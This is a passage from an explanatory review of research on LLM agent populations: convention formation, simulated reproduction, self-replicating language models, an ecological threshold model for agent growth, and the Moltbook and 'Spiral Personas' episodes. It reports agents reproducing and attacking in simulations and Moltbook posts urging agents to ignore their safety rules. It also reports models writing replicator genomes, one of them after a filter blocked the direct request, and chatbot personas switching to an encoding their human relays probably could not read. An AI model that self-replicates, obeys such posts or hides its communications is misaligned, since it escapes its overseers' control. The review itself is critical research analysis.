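The alphabet experiment failed as a test of group agreement because the model tended to pick A. Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by offering ten letters that didn't include A. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. An agent saw the results of its last five meetings, but its prompt didn't mention the larger population. The order of the letters changed every time, so no letter had a consistent advantage from being first on the list.

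The groups had 24 agents, all copies of one of four models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There were 20 to 40 runs with each model. With three of the models, the agents were all using the same letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

The prompt supplied the letters and the reward for matching, but didn't specify which letter the agents should settle on. Runs with identical weights ended on different letters, so the weights alone can't have determined the result. Once the agents had settled on a letter, their memories kept it in use. An agent that remembers five successes with one letter uses it again, which gives its next partner another success to remember. This is good evidence of a pattern that a group maintains, although the agents meet only because the software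 pairs them.

However, some letters became the convention far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and followed Llama 3.1 through its first few meetings. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time. After a success it almost always repeated its letter, and after a failure it almost always switched. At the third meeting M's share rose to 56.3%, and in full runs M usually became the convention.

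The asymmetry appears when an agent has failed once with each letter and so has mixed evidence. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q 45.1% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have returned to its first letter equally often in both cases.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can arise among individually unbiased agents. The agents' first choices are unbiased, but a single agent does show the bias when it responds to a particular history. The bias is therefore in the weights, and interaction brings it out by producing the histories that trigger it. Testing agents with empty memories can't detect such a bias, so it doesn't fully control for shared weights.

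Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group held its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Comparable experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

The model's preferred letter was harder to displace in every case. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it even without dissenters, so a population can't always sustain a convention that all its members follow. These models are now old, and the thresholds differed so much between them that they give little indication of the threshold for a current model.

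### A world where agents can reproduce

Sugarscape is a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a version with language-model agents on a 30 by 30 grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay in place, and they gained 50 from each item of food. They died when their energy ran out. An agent could use 150 units to reproduce, and the software then added another agent to the world.

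In an experiment where food was abundant and agents could neither attack nor share, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps. Because the agents were not instructed to reproduce, Masumori and Ikegami suggest that they have an intrinsic reproductive drive. But the prompt offered reproduction as an action and stated what it required, and the reply format listed "reproduce" as one of six moves. An agent choosing moves at random would reproduce about one turn in six when it met the requirements, so a random population with plenty of food could also grow. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk but gave no random baseline for reproduction.

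The software also did all the copying. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model picks an option it is given. The growth is not evidence either way about whether self-copying can appear where no such option exists.

Further runs lasted 1,000 steps, allowed attacks and sharing, and stopped reproduction at 60 agents. In the same world, GPT-4o agents shared often and sometimes attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce frequently and shared little. This suggests that each strategy came from the model's weights.

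The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials (five of six), but in only 17% (one of six) when the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either wording. These samples are too small to establish the size of the effect, but a tendency to attack that may depend on one sentence in the prompt is hard to describe as an instinct.

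### Texts that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world that starts with 20 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, all running the same DeepSeek model. They gather food, exchange messages, reproduce and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave behind "artifacts", named pieces of text that stay on the grid for other agents to read, edit, carry or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of the world for up to 3,000 steps, with five random seeds each.

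In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. No agent lived beyond 100 steps, so the membership turned over completely at least sixteen times in a run of that length. Texts persisted through these turnovers. One family of texts began as notes about first encounters, developed into proposals for collaboration and ended as a detailed plan for sharing energy. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 175 generations.

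Replacing the members is the right kind of test for whether a culture maintains itself, and this one appears to. But every newcomer is another copy of the same model, so it could write a similar text without having seen the old one. To address this, the researchers ran a version called "Inert", in which agents could create artifacts but not perceive them afterwards.

Chains of descent became much shallower in the Inert world, but the method nearly guarantees that result. The researchers used Claude models to read the logs and decide which earlier artifacts had influenced each new one, and there was little influence to find if an agent couldn't see any earlier artifacts. Comparing the texts themselves, without information about who could see what, would better test how much the agents reinvented.

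The Inert groups had the least collective memory and the least division of labour, so access to the texts seemed to help agents coordinate. But cultural norms, as labelled by the Claude models, were most frequent in these groups. The researchers explain this by noting that agents can pass on norms by talking. Another possible explanation is that copies of one model, which share weights, write down the same norms independently. The Inert populations also lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average, so populations didn't need visible texts to survive.

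The prompt had already suggested some of the behaviour. It described each agent as an "autonomous living being" and suggested exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. Its list of personality traits included fertility, with high fertility described as a strong reproductive drive. Removing the suggestions while keeping the traits hardly changed how long populations lasted (1,590 steps), but reduced the number of artifacts per agent from 5.3 to 2.3. Encouraging agents to be creative raised the number of artifacts per agent to 9.6, but they neglected food, and populations died out after 108 steps on average.

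The artifacts also vary in how far they sustain themselves. An agent can give a text an unlimited lifespan, and the text then lasts, like a salt crystal, because nothing removes it. A text that each generation reads and rewrites comes closer to von Neumann's description. To test for inheritance, an experimenter would have to alter an artifact mid-run and see whether its descendants carried the change. The published controls switch the whole medium on or off, so they can't be used to test whether any one text is inherited.

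### Fifty agents with no goal

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same social world ten times from the same starting point in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Each world had 50 agents with fixed personas, who wrote their own memories. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and nobody assigned them a task. The main experiment used a single Qwen model, and each run lasted about 70 hours.

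In every world, agents contacted many others at first, then focused on a few lasting partners. Alisch and colleagues called a pair "sustained" if it had been in contact in at least seven consecutive hours. From one hour to the next, 57% of pairs that were talking but not yet sustained stopped, and only about 4% became sustained. Sustained pairs had an 81% chance of continuing for another hour. At that rate they would last about five more hours on average, so most are not permanent.

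The longer two agents had been in contact, the more likely they were to stay in contact. Contact may strengthen the tie, or unsuited pairs may drop out early and leave the well-matched ones. The repeated worlds give some support to the second explanation, because some of the same pairs formed in several of them. Alisch and colleagues calculated what chance would produce by shuffling the record of who had bonded with whom while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten worlds were 2.7 times as common in the actual records as in the shuffled ones.

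They take this recurrence as evidence that the social structure belongs to the population rather than to a single run. The recurrence also means that something in the starting conditions favours particular pairs. Every agent has the same weights, so the difference between pairs must begin with the personas, but similarity between personas hardly predicted which pairs would last. The first two hours of contact were a better predictor. Alisch and colleagues used measurements of the model's internal activity to score the emotions and traits each agent expressed. Pairs whose expression was both similar and unusually strong were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely as average to become sustained.

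Alisch and colleagues detected the recurrence of particular pairs only in the main configuration, not in those with other models or sets of personas. Some of those alternatives had only five worlds, too few to detect it, and in others the agents didn't form selective pairs at all.

In their most informative control, they took saved copies of agents outside the running world and gave one agent's memory to another, leaving the recipient's persona in place. In 20 such pairings, the recipient's answers to a set of personality tests moved about 60% of the way toward those of the memory's original owner. Exchanging personas instead had a slightly smaller effect. When they swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted the world, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

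Both agents in a swap have the same weights, so the weights can't account for the difference that moves with the memory. The agent writes the memory and keeps adding to it, and the memory influences what the agent does next. This result meets the test of causation better than anything in the goal-free conversations. But all 20 pairings used the same donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and a less distinctive donor might have had less effect.

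These experiments concern what one agent carries and don't test what holds a pair together. Alisch and colleagues shuffled ties in their records, but none of the studies involved shuffling messages in a running world. A researcher could restart a world from Alisch and colleagues' saved checkpoints and replace each partner's messages with similar ones from another pair. This would show whether a lasting pair depends on what its two members write to each other, or whether both would have kept writing to anyone who kept replying.

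## Language models as replicators and the growth of agent populations

In the Sugarscape experiments, an agent could choose to reproduce, but the software made each new agent and gave it the same model as its parent. A language model replicates itself only if its own output produces another working model. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built small models that do this and asked which ways of reproducing let a line of models evolve.

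### What a model could pass on

The cheapest way to reproduce a model is to copy the file that holds its weights. If one model differed from another, its copies would keep the difference. But exact copying never creates a difference, so selection has nothing to work on. Hintze compares it with four other modes:

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
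|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying the weights | the exact weights | none | copying a file | replicates but can't evolve |
| genome | a text that trains a new network | errors in writing the text | training a small network | selection improves the copying |
| weights as genome | the weights, slightly changed | a program that the weights produce | copying a file | populations die out, stall or stop mutating |
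| teaching | a genome and part of the parent's knowledge | errors in the parent's output | days of computing | copies the genome well, the knowledge poorly |
| copying and further training | the weights and a set of training texts | changes to the texts | one round of training | not tested |

### From genome to offspring and back

In the second mode, the genome is a Python program. A restricted environment, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the same cycle for every genome:

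1. The box runs the genome, which writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer builds a new network and trains it to continue the phrase "Let there be life!" with the full text of the genome.
3. The box gives the trained network that phrase and samples its output one byte at a time, until the network produces an end marker.
4. The sampled text is the offspring's genome, and the box runs it in turn.

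The genome serves both as instructions and as text to copy, like the description in von Neumann's machine. No program can read another's directory, so an offspring can't copy its parent's weights directly. For each byte, the network gives a probability to every possible value, and the box draws one at random using those probabilities. A network that has memorised its genome imperfectly will therefore sometimes write a wrong byte, and these errors are the mutations.

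The first ancestor is 1,791 bytes long and trains a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. All the others carried lethal mutations. In one, the instruction to save the model as "offspring.model" became "ox.tering.model", so the box couldn't find the file. Four characters in a row are wrong, probably because each byte depends on the ones before it, so one error makes the next more likely.

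A line can easily survive this death rate because about 14 of 20 offspring still work. But if every mutation is lethal, nobody can see whether mutations are inherited. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the network copies but Python ignores. One offspring had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment, and it passed the error to all 20 of its children. One of those children passed it to all 20 of its own, which shows that mutations can be inherited.

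A similar, earlier system, described in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021), started with a single program that trained a network to reproduce the program's own code. Each program made two offspring and, by design, changed a few of their settings, such as the learning rate. At most 16 programs could run at once, so slow ones risked removal before they had reproduced. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. Only those settings could vary, whereas in Hintze's system an error can occur anywhere in the text.

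### Selection on a poor copier

To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze needed an ancestor that copied badly but could survive mutation. The ancestor's settings came from 48 comment lines, each a small sum, and the trainer skipped any line garbled by an error. Only about 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

A population of 100 then competed. Each member had the same computing budget and used what remained after its own training to produce offspring. The ancestor could produce 24, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies, barely enough to replace it. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 members could reproduce.

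Two mutations rescued the population. Each deleted a line break, which fused two of the comment lines and disabled both. The first made the network slightly wider and the second raised its learning rate. By generation 16, 92% of copies were exact, and every surviving member carried both mutations. This is only one run, but it is unusually easy to trace how the mutations improved copying and then took over the population.

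The rule for choosing parents mattered a great deal. In an earlier run, the software favoured members that replicated fast, whether or not their offspring worked. The fastest was a mutant that barely trained its network. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Hintze also followed single lines of descent, in which the software picked the best child at each step. One genome carried an abridged short story that had no effect on its success. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Another genome carried 100 facts, 26 of which mutated. A third carried 64 letters that controlled play in a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The software selected for performance in the game, and the line reached a perfect score after 107 steps.

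That last result depended on a trainer designed to vary those 64 letters while copying the rest faithfully. The search worked about as fast when an ordinary program mutated the letters instead of a language model. The model therefore did the copying but added no special skill at finding solutions.

### Populations that stop mutating

Training a new network for every offspring takes a lot of computation. In the third mode, the network's weights are the genome, and the network writes a program that copies those weights with small random changes. The program also contains a controller for the same game, and networks whose controllers play better have more offspring.

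Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The ancestor had 10,761 weights. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so a child differed from its parent in about one weight on average. Most populations at this rate died out as harmful changes accumulated. Lower rates slowed the decline, but play hardly improved. The ancestor handled 50% of trials correctly, and its descendants averaged 57–60%.

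Twelve of the populations at the highest mutation rate survived by ceasing to mutate. In all twelve, a change in the weights had put a comment symbol in the middle of the line that mutates the weights, so Python ignored the rest of that line. These programs then copied their weights exactly, so none of their children carried a new lethal mutation. They outbred the others but lost the ability to adapt. When Hintze prevented any child identical to its parent from reproducing, all 80 populations died out.

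Mutation doesn't always fall to zero. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had to learn to copy a string of 100 bits, which encoded its design, while also learning to recognise handwritten digits. The mutation rate fell 175-fold, to 0.04 errors per copy. Some errors remain because each generation has to learn to copy again and does so imperfectly, whereas in Hintze's frozen populations an ordinary file operation does the copying without errors.

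Copying and digit recognition also competed. In one of Shvartzman and Ram's lineages, a mutation moved a layer of the network from copying to digit recognition. Recognition accuracy rose from 93% to 96%, but errors per copy rose from below 0.02 to 5.5, and only 6% of offspring survived. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) had reported the same conflict in a network trained to output its own weights, where training tended to favour image recognition at the expense of replication.

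### The cost of teaching a real model

The networks in these experiments store almost nothing except their own genome, but a useful language model contains far more information than a genome could hold. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, has 600 million weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. It can't write all that out for its offspring, so the offspring has to be trained on samples of the parent's output.

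Hintze first trained Qwen3-0.6B to produce a suitable genome. A child model started with random weights and learned to match its parent's probabilities for each next token, with regular practice on the genome. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes the child produced for its own offspring worked. It gained its parent's knowledge much more slowly, and after two billion tokens had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over guessing on seven standard tests.

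Training that child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that training 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Hintze suggests these children would know about two-thirds of what the parent knows, but this is uncertain, because the curve that best fits the test scores levels off at 41% and a straight line fits equally well. Later generations would probably lose more, because each would learn from an already weaker parent, but Hintze measured only the first generation.

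### Every ancestor had an author

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote all of Hintze's ancestral genomes on request and ran the experiments. These populations were therefore seeded, as Tierra's was, and Hintze explicitly leaves open how a replicator could arise without a designer.

Other models can write such a seed. Hintze gave them a description of the box, asked for a genome and returned error reports for up to five rounds. Five of nine flagship models produced a genome with working grandchildren, as did two of seven mid-sized models with public weights. None of the 18 models Hintze ran locally succeeded. Opus 5.5 was among the flagship failures because its provider's filter blocked the direct request, although it had written the other genomes as a coding assistant.

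The shortest of these genomes is 1,209 bytes long. A random string of that length would match it about once in 10²⁹⁰⁰ tries. This figure exaggerates the difficulty, because many other strings would also work. Still, a replicator in BFF needs the equivalent of only about three specific bytes, so a random soup of Python text is a very unpromising place to look for a first language-model replicator.

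In the weak sense of "unseeded", the odds are different, because a model that can write a genome when asked might also write one unasked, for instance as a step in some other task. Hintze's experiments show that the strongest models can write a genome, but they don't measure how often a model would do so without a request.

Two other studies come closer to an unseeded start, though neither produces a new language model. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly fed a model's reply back to it as the next prompt. Even from a random string of letters and numbers, the replies soon settled into near-identical offers of help. Across 15 runs per model, a small Qwen model took a median of 13 steps to start repeating itself, and the larger Mistral about 191. The researchers call the repeated texts self-replicating, but a model that offered help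 in response to any prompt would give the same result. Only a test of inheritance, which has not yet been done for TerraLingua's artifacts either, could distinguish the two explanations.

In *Social Neural Network Soups with Surprise Minimization* (2023), Zorn, Illium and colleagues started with tiny networks whose weights were random, so nothing in them came from human text. Each network had 26 weights and counted as a self-replicator if it could output all of them almost exactly. Earlier soups of this kind had become stable only when researchers trained the networks to replicate. Zorn and colleagues instead trained them to predict one another's effects and copying errors, and added an unchanging "catalyst" network that could alter the others. Their soup became similarly stable. Although the starting weights were random, the researchers designed the training goals and the catalyst. TheTest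 for replication is also lenient, because a network whose weights are all zero outputs only zeros in this setup and therefore passes.

### How cooperation creates a threshold

Whether a population of agents grows is a separate question from how it began. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) took up the question of growth in *Ecology of AI Agents*, after OpenAI's agents used a message board they had made themselves to coordinate. They borrow from ecology, as do Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), whose *The Ecology of AI Risk* derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. Crawley and Tanaka define a member of the population as any active AI system that can help add further members. A member need not be a copy of another, so growth in their model isn't evidence of self-replication.

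Suppose first that the members work independently. Each makes an attempt lasting a time T, succeeds with probability q and then adds k members on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction m of its members. A population of N gains kqN and loses mN, so

dN/dt = N(kq − m)/T

The population grows if q is greater than m/k and shrinks if q is smaller. Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so a population of ten changes at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand, and there is no critical size it must reach before it can grow.

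Now suppose that all the members cooperate on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds k new members for each existing one:

dN/dt = N[kp(N) − m]/T

The term in brackets now depends on population size. If larger groups succeed more often, there may be a size at which p(N) reaches m/k. The population shrinks below that size and grows above it, even though no member has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

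To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each extra level of depth removes a fixed share of the remaining failures but multiplies the work required. If the work a group can do is proportional to its size, then

1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate in a group of size N₀ and β measures the gain from cooperation. Setting p(N) equal to m/k gives the critical size:

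N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − m/k)]^(1/β)

In an illustrative example not based on any real agents, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, with β = 0.035, k = 0.5 and m = 0.1. Growth then requires a success rate above 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and N_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463.

| Members | Chance of success | Average gain per attempt | Loss per attempt | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10% | −5.0% |
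| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 10% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 11.1% | 10% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 10% | +4.1% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 of these agents would see the group shrink and could wrongly conclude that a group of any size would shrink. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing larger groups step by step in controlled conditions. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for agents cooperating on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

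### Constant losses and unlimited resources

The threshold is very sensitive to β, because 1/β appears as an exponent. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to a security benchmark that OpenAI had run with 1, 4 and 16 agents. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example above, the threshold is about 1,800 members at the lowest estimate of β and about 90 at the highest. Each fit uses three data points, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add members.

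The model assumes that the loss m stays constant as the population grows. But a larger population may be easier to notice and shut down, and even a small increase in losses could change the result. In the example, doubling the population raises the average gain by about one percentage point. If each doubling from 16 members upward also raised the loss by one point, gains would never catch up with losses and no population would grow. Losses could also fall with size, which would lower the threshold.

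The model also assumes that k doesn't change with N, so resources never run out. If k instead falls linearly with N and reaches zero at 20,000 members, the example population grows only when it has between about 570 and 4,800 members. If k reaches zero at 10,000, the population doesn't grow at any size. Limited resources may therefore impose a ceiling as well as a threshold, or prevent growth entirely.

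Crawley and Tanaka relax a different assumption, that a group's useful work is proportional to its size. If work grows more slowly than the group, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to 1,714. If a shared bottleneck makes the work level off, the threshold is about 550, but when β is below about 0.026 there is no threshold and every population shrinks. If crowding eventually reduces the total work, a population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 members.

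A less obvious assumption is that a successful joint attempt adds members in proportion to the group's size. If each success added a fixed number instead, the gain per member would shrink as the group grew, because p(N) rises much more slowly than N. Larger groups would then be worse at sustaining themselves, and the Allee threshold would disappear.

The equation also follows the average population, which can differ from a typical one when the whole population depends on a shared attempt. In the example, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. About 3.2 failures cancel one success, so a typical population needs a success rate of nearly 24% to hold its size. It reaches that rate at about 1,900 members. Between 463 and 1,900 members, a few lucky runs raise the average while most populations tend to shrink.

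None of this explains where a population comes from. When N is zero, dN/dt is also zero, so the equation never produces a first member. A strong Allee effect makes an unseeded start harder, because a single newcomer is far below the threshold and its descendants will probably die out. The branching process described earlier has no such threshold, so one copy can found a population if it reproduces well enough. When people deploy agents by the thousand, the population may start above the threshold.

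## Patterns observed in public: Moltbook and chatbot personas

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and invented a secret language. Moltbook had far more agents than any laboratory experiment with language-model agents, but nobody controlled who joined or what owners told their agents to write. The same problem arose in 2025, when ChatGPT users posted texts online that brought out similar mystical characters in other people's chats.

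### How agents use Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language-model agent active on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner installs a "skill", a file of instructions from Moltbook, one of which is to add Moltbook to the agent's list of recurring tasks. OpenClaw's timer, the "heartbeat", then wakes the agent at intervals, about every four hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

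In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected one agent's set-up. Whenever the agent wrote something, its model received about 25,300 tokens of fixed material, such as personality files, tool descriptions and instructions. A typical 200-token post made up less than 1% of the input. The agent lost what it had read on Moltbook after each session unless it wrote a note to a memory file. A text can still last on the server, where other agents may read and rework it.

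The fixed material also helps explain what agents write about. This agent's personality file contained the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". An agent with that line in its input can easily write about memory and death without having read a post about them on Moltbook.

### A religion with 51 subscribers

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. A keyword search found nearly 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy, and about 20,000 of religion. Fifty communities were about religion. The best known was Crustafarianism, which had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that consciousness is a kind of moulting. It promised agents survival after death through backups of their personality files.

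The topics also changed in a regular order. Talk of group identity dominated the first two days, then declined as governance and economic topics grew. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a society maturing from tribal bonding to stable institutions. But newcomers to any site introduce themselves first, which could also explain the early talk of identity, and keyword counts can't show whether the agents had a working government or were only posting about one. Crustafarianism had 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

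Zhang and colleagues are sceptical of the social life they found. Only 4.1% of 148,273 interacting pairs had replied to each other, no chain of replies was more than four levels deep, and 47% of communities became inactive within an hour of being created. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts on the site over 40 days and measured 3.3% reciprocity, compared with 22% on Twitter. These figures are strong evidence against lasting relationships. They matter less for self-copying texts, which can spread without replies, as chain letters do.

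### Separating agents from their owners

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which posts came from agents acting on their own. An agent should post at regular intervals when it follows its heartbeat and at irregular intervals when its owner prompts it. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while three posts in quick succession followed by a 15-hour gap give a value well above 1.

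The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed those below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and left the rest unclassified. Li then looked for the first account to post each of six viral stories:

| Story | First account or likely source | Share of content before and after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
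| consciousness | irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% |
| cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | fell 2.5-fold |
| hostility to humans | in between | 0.43% → 0.06% |
| "my human" | Moltbook's own suggestions | 17.2% → 4.4% |
| secret languages | unclear | 0.75% → 0.48% |

Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after security researchers found its database unprotected. Agents needed new credentials to return, so Li takes the stories' declines as a sign that they had depended on people. But "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's suggested topics, fell more steeply than Crustafarianism, so a decline doesn't show that people were behind a story.

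The timing test has more serious problems. An agent that posts unprompted at a random one in five of its heartbeats will have a coefficient of about 0.9. Such an agent would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. The shutdown could also make a regular agent look irregular, because Li's stated method uses every interval between an author's posts. Twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours give a coefficient of about 1.4.

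Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. One of these 99 had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person to do by hand. Irregular timing therefore doesn't imply that a person is typing, though their measure differs from Li's because it includes comments as well as posts. A person may also have written the script an agent runs, so automation doesn't imply independence.

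Li relied on the shutdown to validate the method but gives two incompatible accounts of what followed. In one, human-operated agents returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In the other, heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners did, and the autonomous share rose to 47.9%. Other checks offer little support for the method. In a version released five days earlier, Li had found that irregular posters were more likely to belong to owners with no Twitter followers, but the larger sample showed no significant link between timing and ownership.

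Even without the timing test, human involvement in the viral stories is likely. Li recounts that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

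Popularity is an equally poor guide to what agents preferred. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of one another. Three of those accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list, with scores from about 586,000 to 731,000. Another post contained working code to exploit a flaw in the voting system.

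### Does anything pass between agents?

Agents could have picked up a pattern and passed it on regardless of who wrote the first post. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs of this in agents' later posts. Like Ko and Geiping, they converted posts into lists of numbers. They compared each post an agent commented on with the agent's own 20 posts before the comment and 20 after it. On average, the later posts were no closer to the commented-on post than the earlier ones were. The result was nearly the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

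In a similar test, agents showed no response to votes. If they had learned from approval, their next ten posts should have moved toward the most popular of their previous ten and away from the least popular. The posts didn't move this way, and shuffling the scores made almost no difference. This fits Dube and colleagues' findings about memory, since an agent that keeps no record of a conversation has little to learn from.

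These averages are good evidence that ordinary conversation on Moltbook left few lasting traces, but a rare text that spread well might not show up in them, just as a single replicator might not show up in a soup's overall statistics. Researchers would have to track individual messages to find such a text.

The clearest example of repeated text on Moltbook was an instruction for minting a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Zhang and colleagues found it 2,411 times, word for word, under 136 agent names, and attribute it to a single operation. About one agent in seven showed some sign of similar coordination. Li cites an analysis by Lin and colleagues in which about a third of all messages duplicated viral templates. Neither count distinguishes agents reposting text they had read from one owner sending it through many accounts.

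Replies to hostile posts, such as those that urged agents to ignore their safety rules, provide the closest thing to a transmission rate. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of these replies as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17% as philosophical discussion. Hostile posts received eight comments on average, so each drew about 0.4 compliant replies. Even if every compliant reply had become a new post of the same kind, each hostile post would have produced fewer than the one new copy a pattern needs to keep spreading. But an agent that agreed with a post might not repost it, and an agent could obey a post without replying to it.

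### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described a pattern among users of ordinary chatbots. Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, by hand. Many belonged to people who believed that they had "awakened" a character in ChatGPT. The characters often had their own names but shared an interest in spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and they used many of the same alchemical symbols. Lopez calls them "Spiral Personas" and proposes a cycle that can be reduced to four steps:

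1. A character of this kind appears in a user's chat, either without any special prompt or after the user pastes in a text meant to produce one.
2. The user grows attached to the character and posts its manifestos online.
3. Together they write and share prompts designed to bring out similar characters. Users call these prompts "seeds", although no experimenter planted them.
4. Other users paste the prompts into their own chats, and some of them repeat the process.

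Users also make "spores", files that describe one character so that it can reappear in a later chat or on another company's model. Some manifestos are explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models, which is a slower way to reproduce. In one exchange, two characters switched to an encoding that the people relaying their messages probably couldn't read.

Lopez tried a few of the awakening prompts on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a character of the expected kind. This is direct evidence for the fourth step, but the sample was small, and Lopez judged the results by impression and did not compare them with results from other mystical prompts. If those worked equally often, the particular text would matter little.

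A success rate of one half also doesn't show that the cycle can sustain itself. If one in ten users with a new character posted a working prompt of their own, each prompt would need more than 20 people to try it, on average, for the number of prompts to grow. Nobody has measured what fraction of these users post a working prompt or how many people try each one.

Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the replicator is the pattern of information that passes through people and models, and that the character is more like a symptom. A character could therefore seem kind, or even be kind, while the text that produces it spreads at its users' expense. Douglas predicts that different ways of spreading should favour different variants. A character that depends on a long private relationship should do its user less harm than one that spreads through public posts, which only requires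 the user to keep posting. If the characters still look uniform in late 2026, Douglas says, selection among them is probably weak, which would count against the theory.

### One model, many users

The rival explanation is that one widely used model tends to produce such characters with a certain kind of user, so they appear in many places without being copied between chats. Experiments in which copies of one model talked to each other have shown that shared weights can lead to similar mystical themes. Lopez suspects that those conversations and the Spiral Personas are the same phenomenon.

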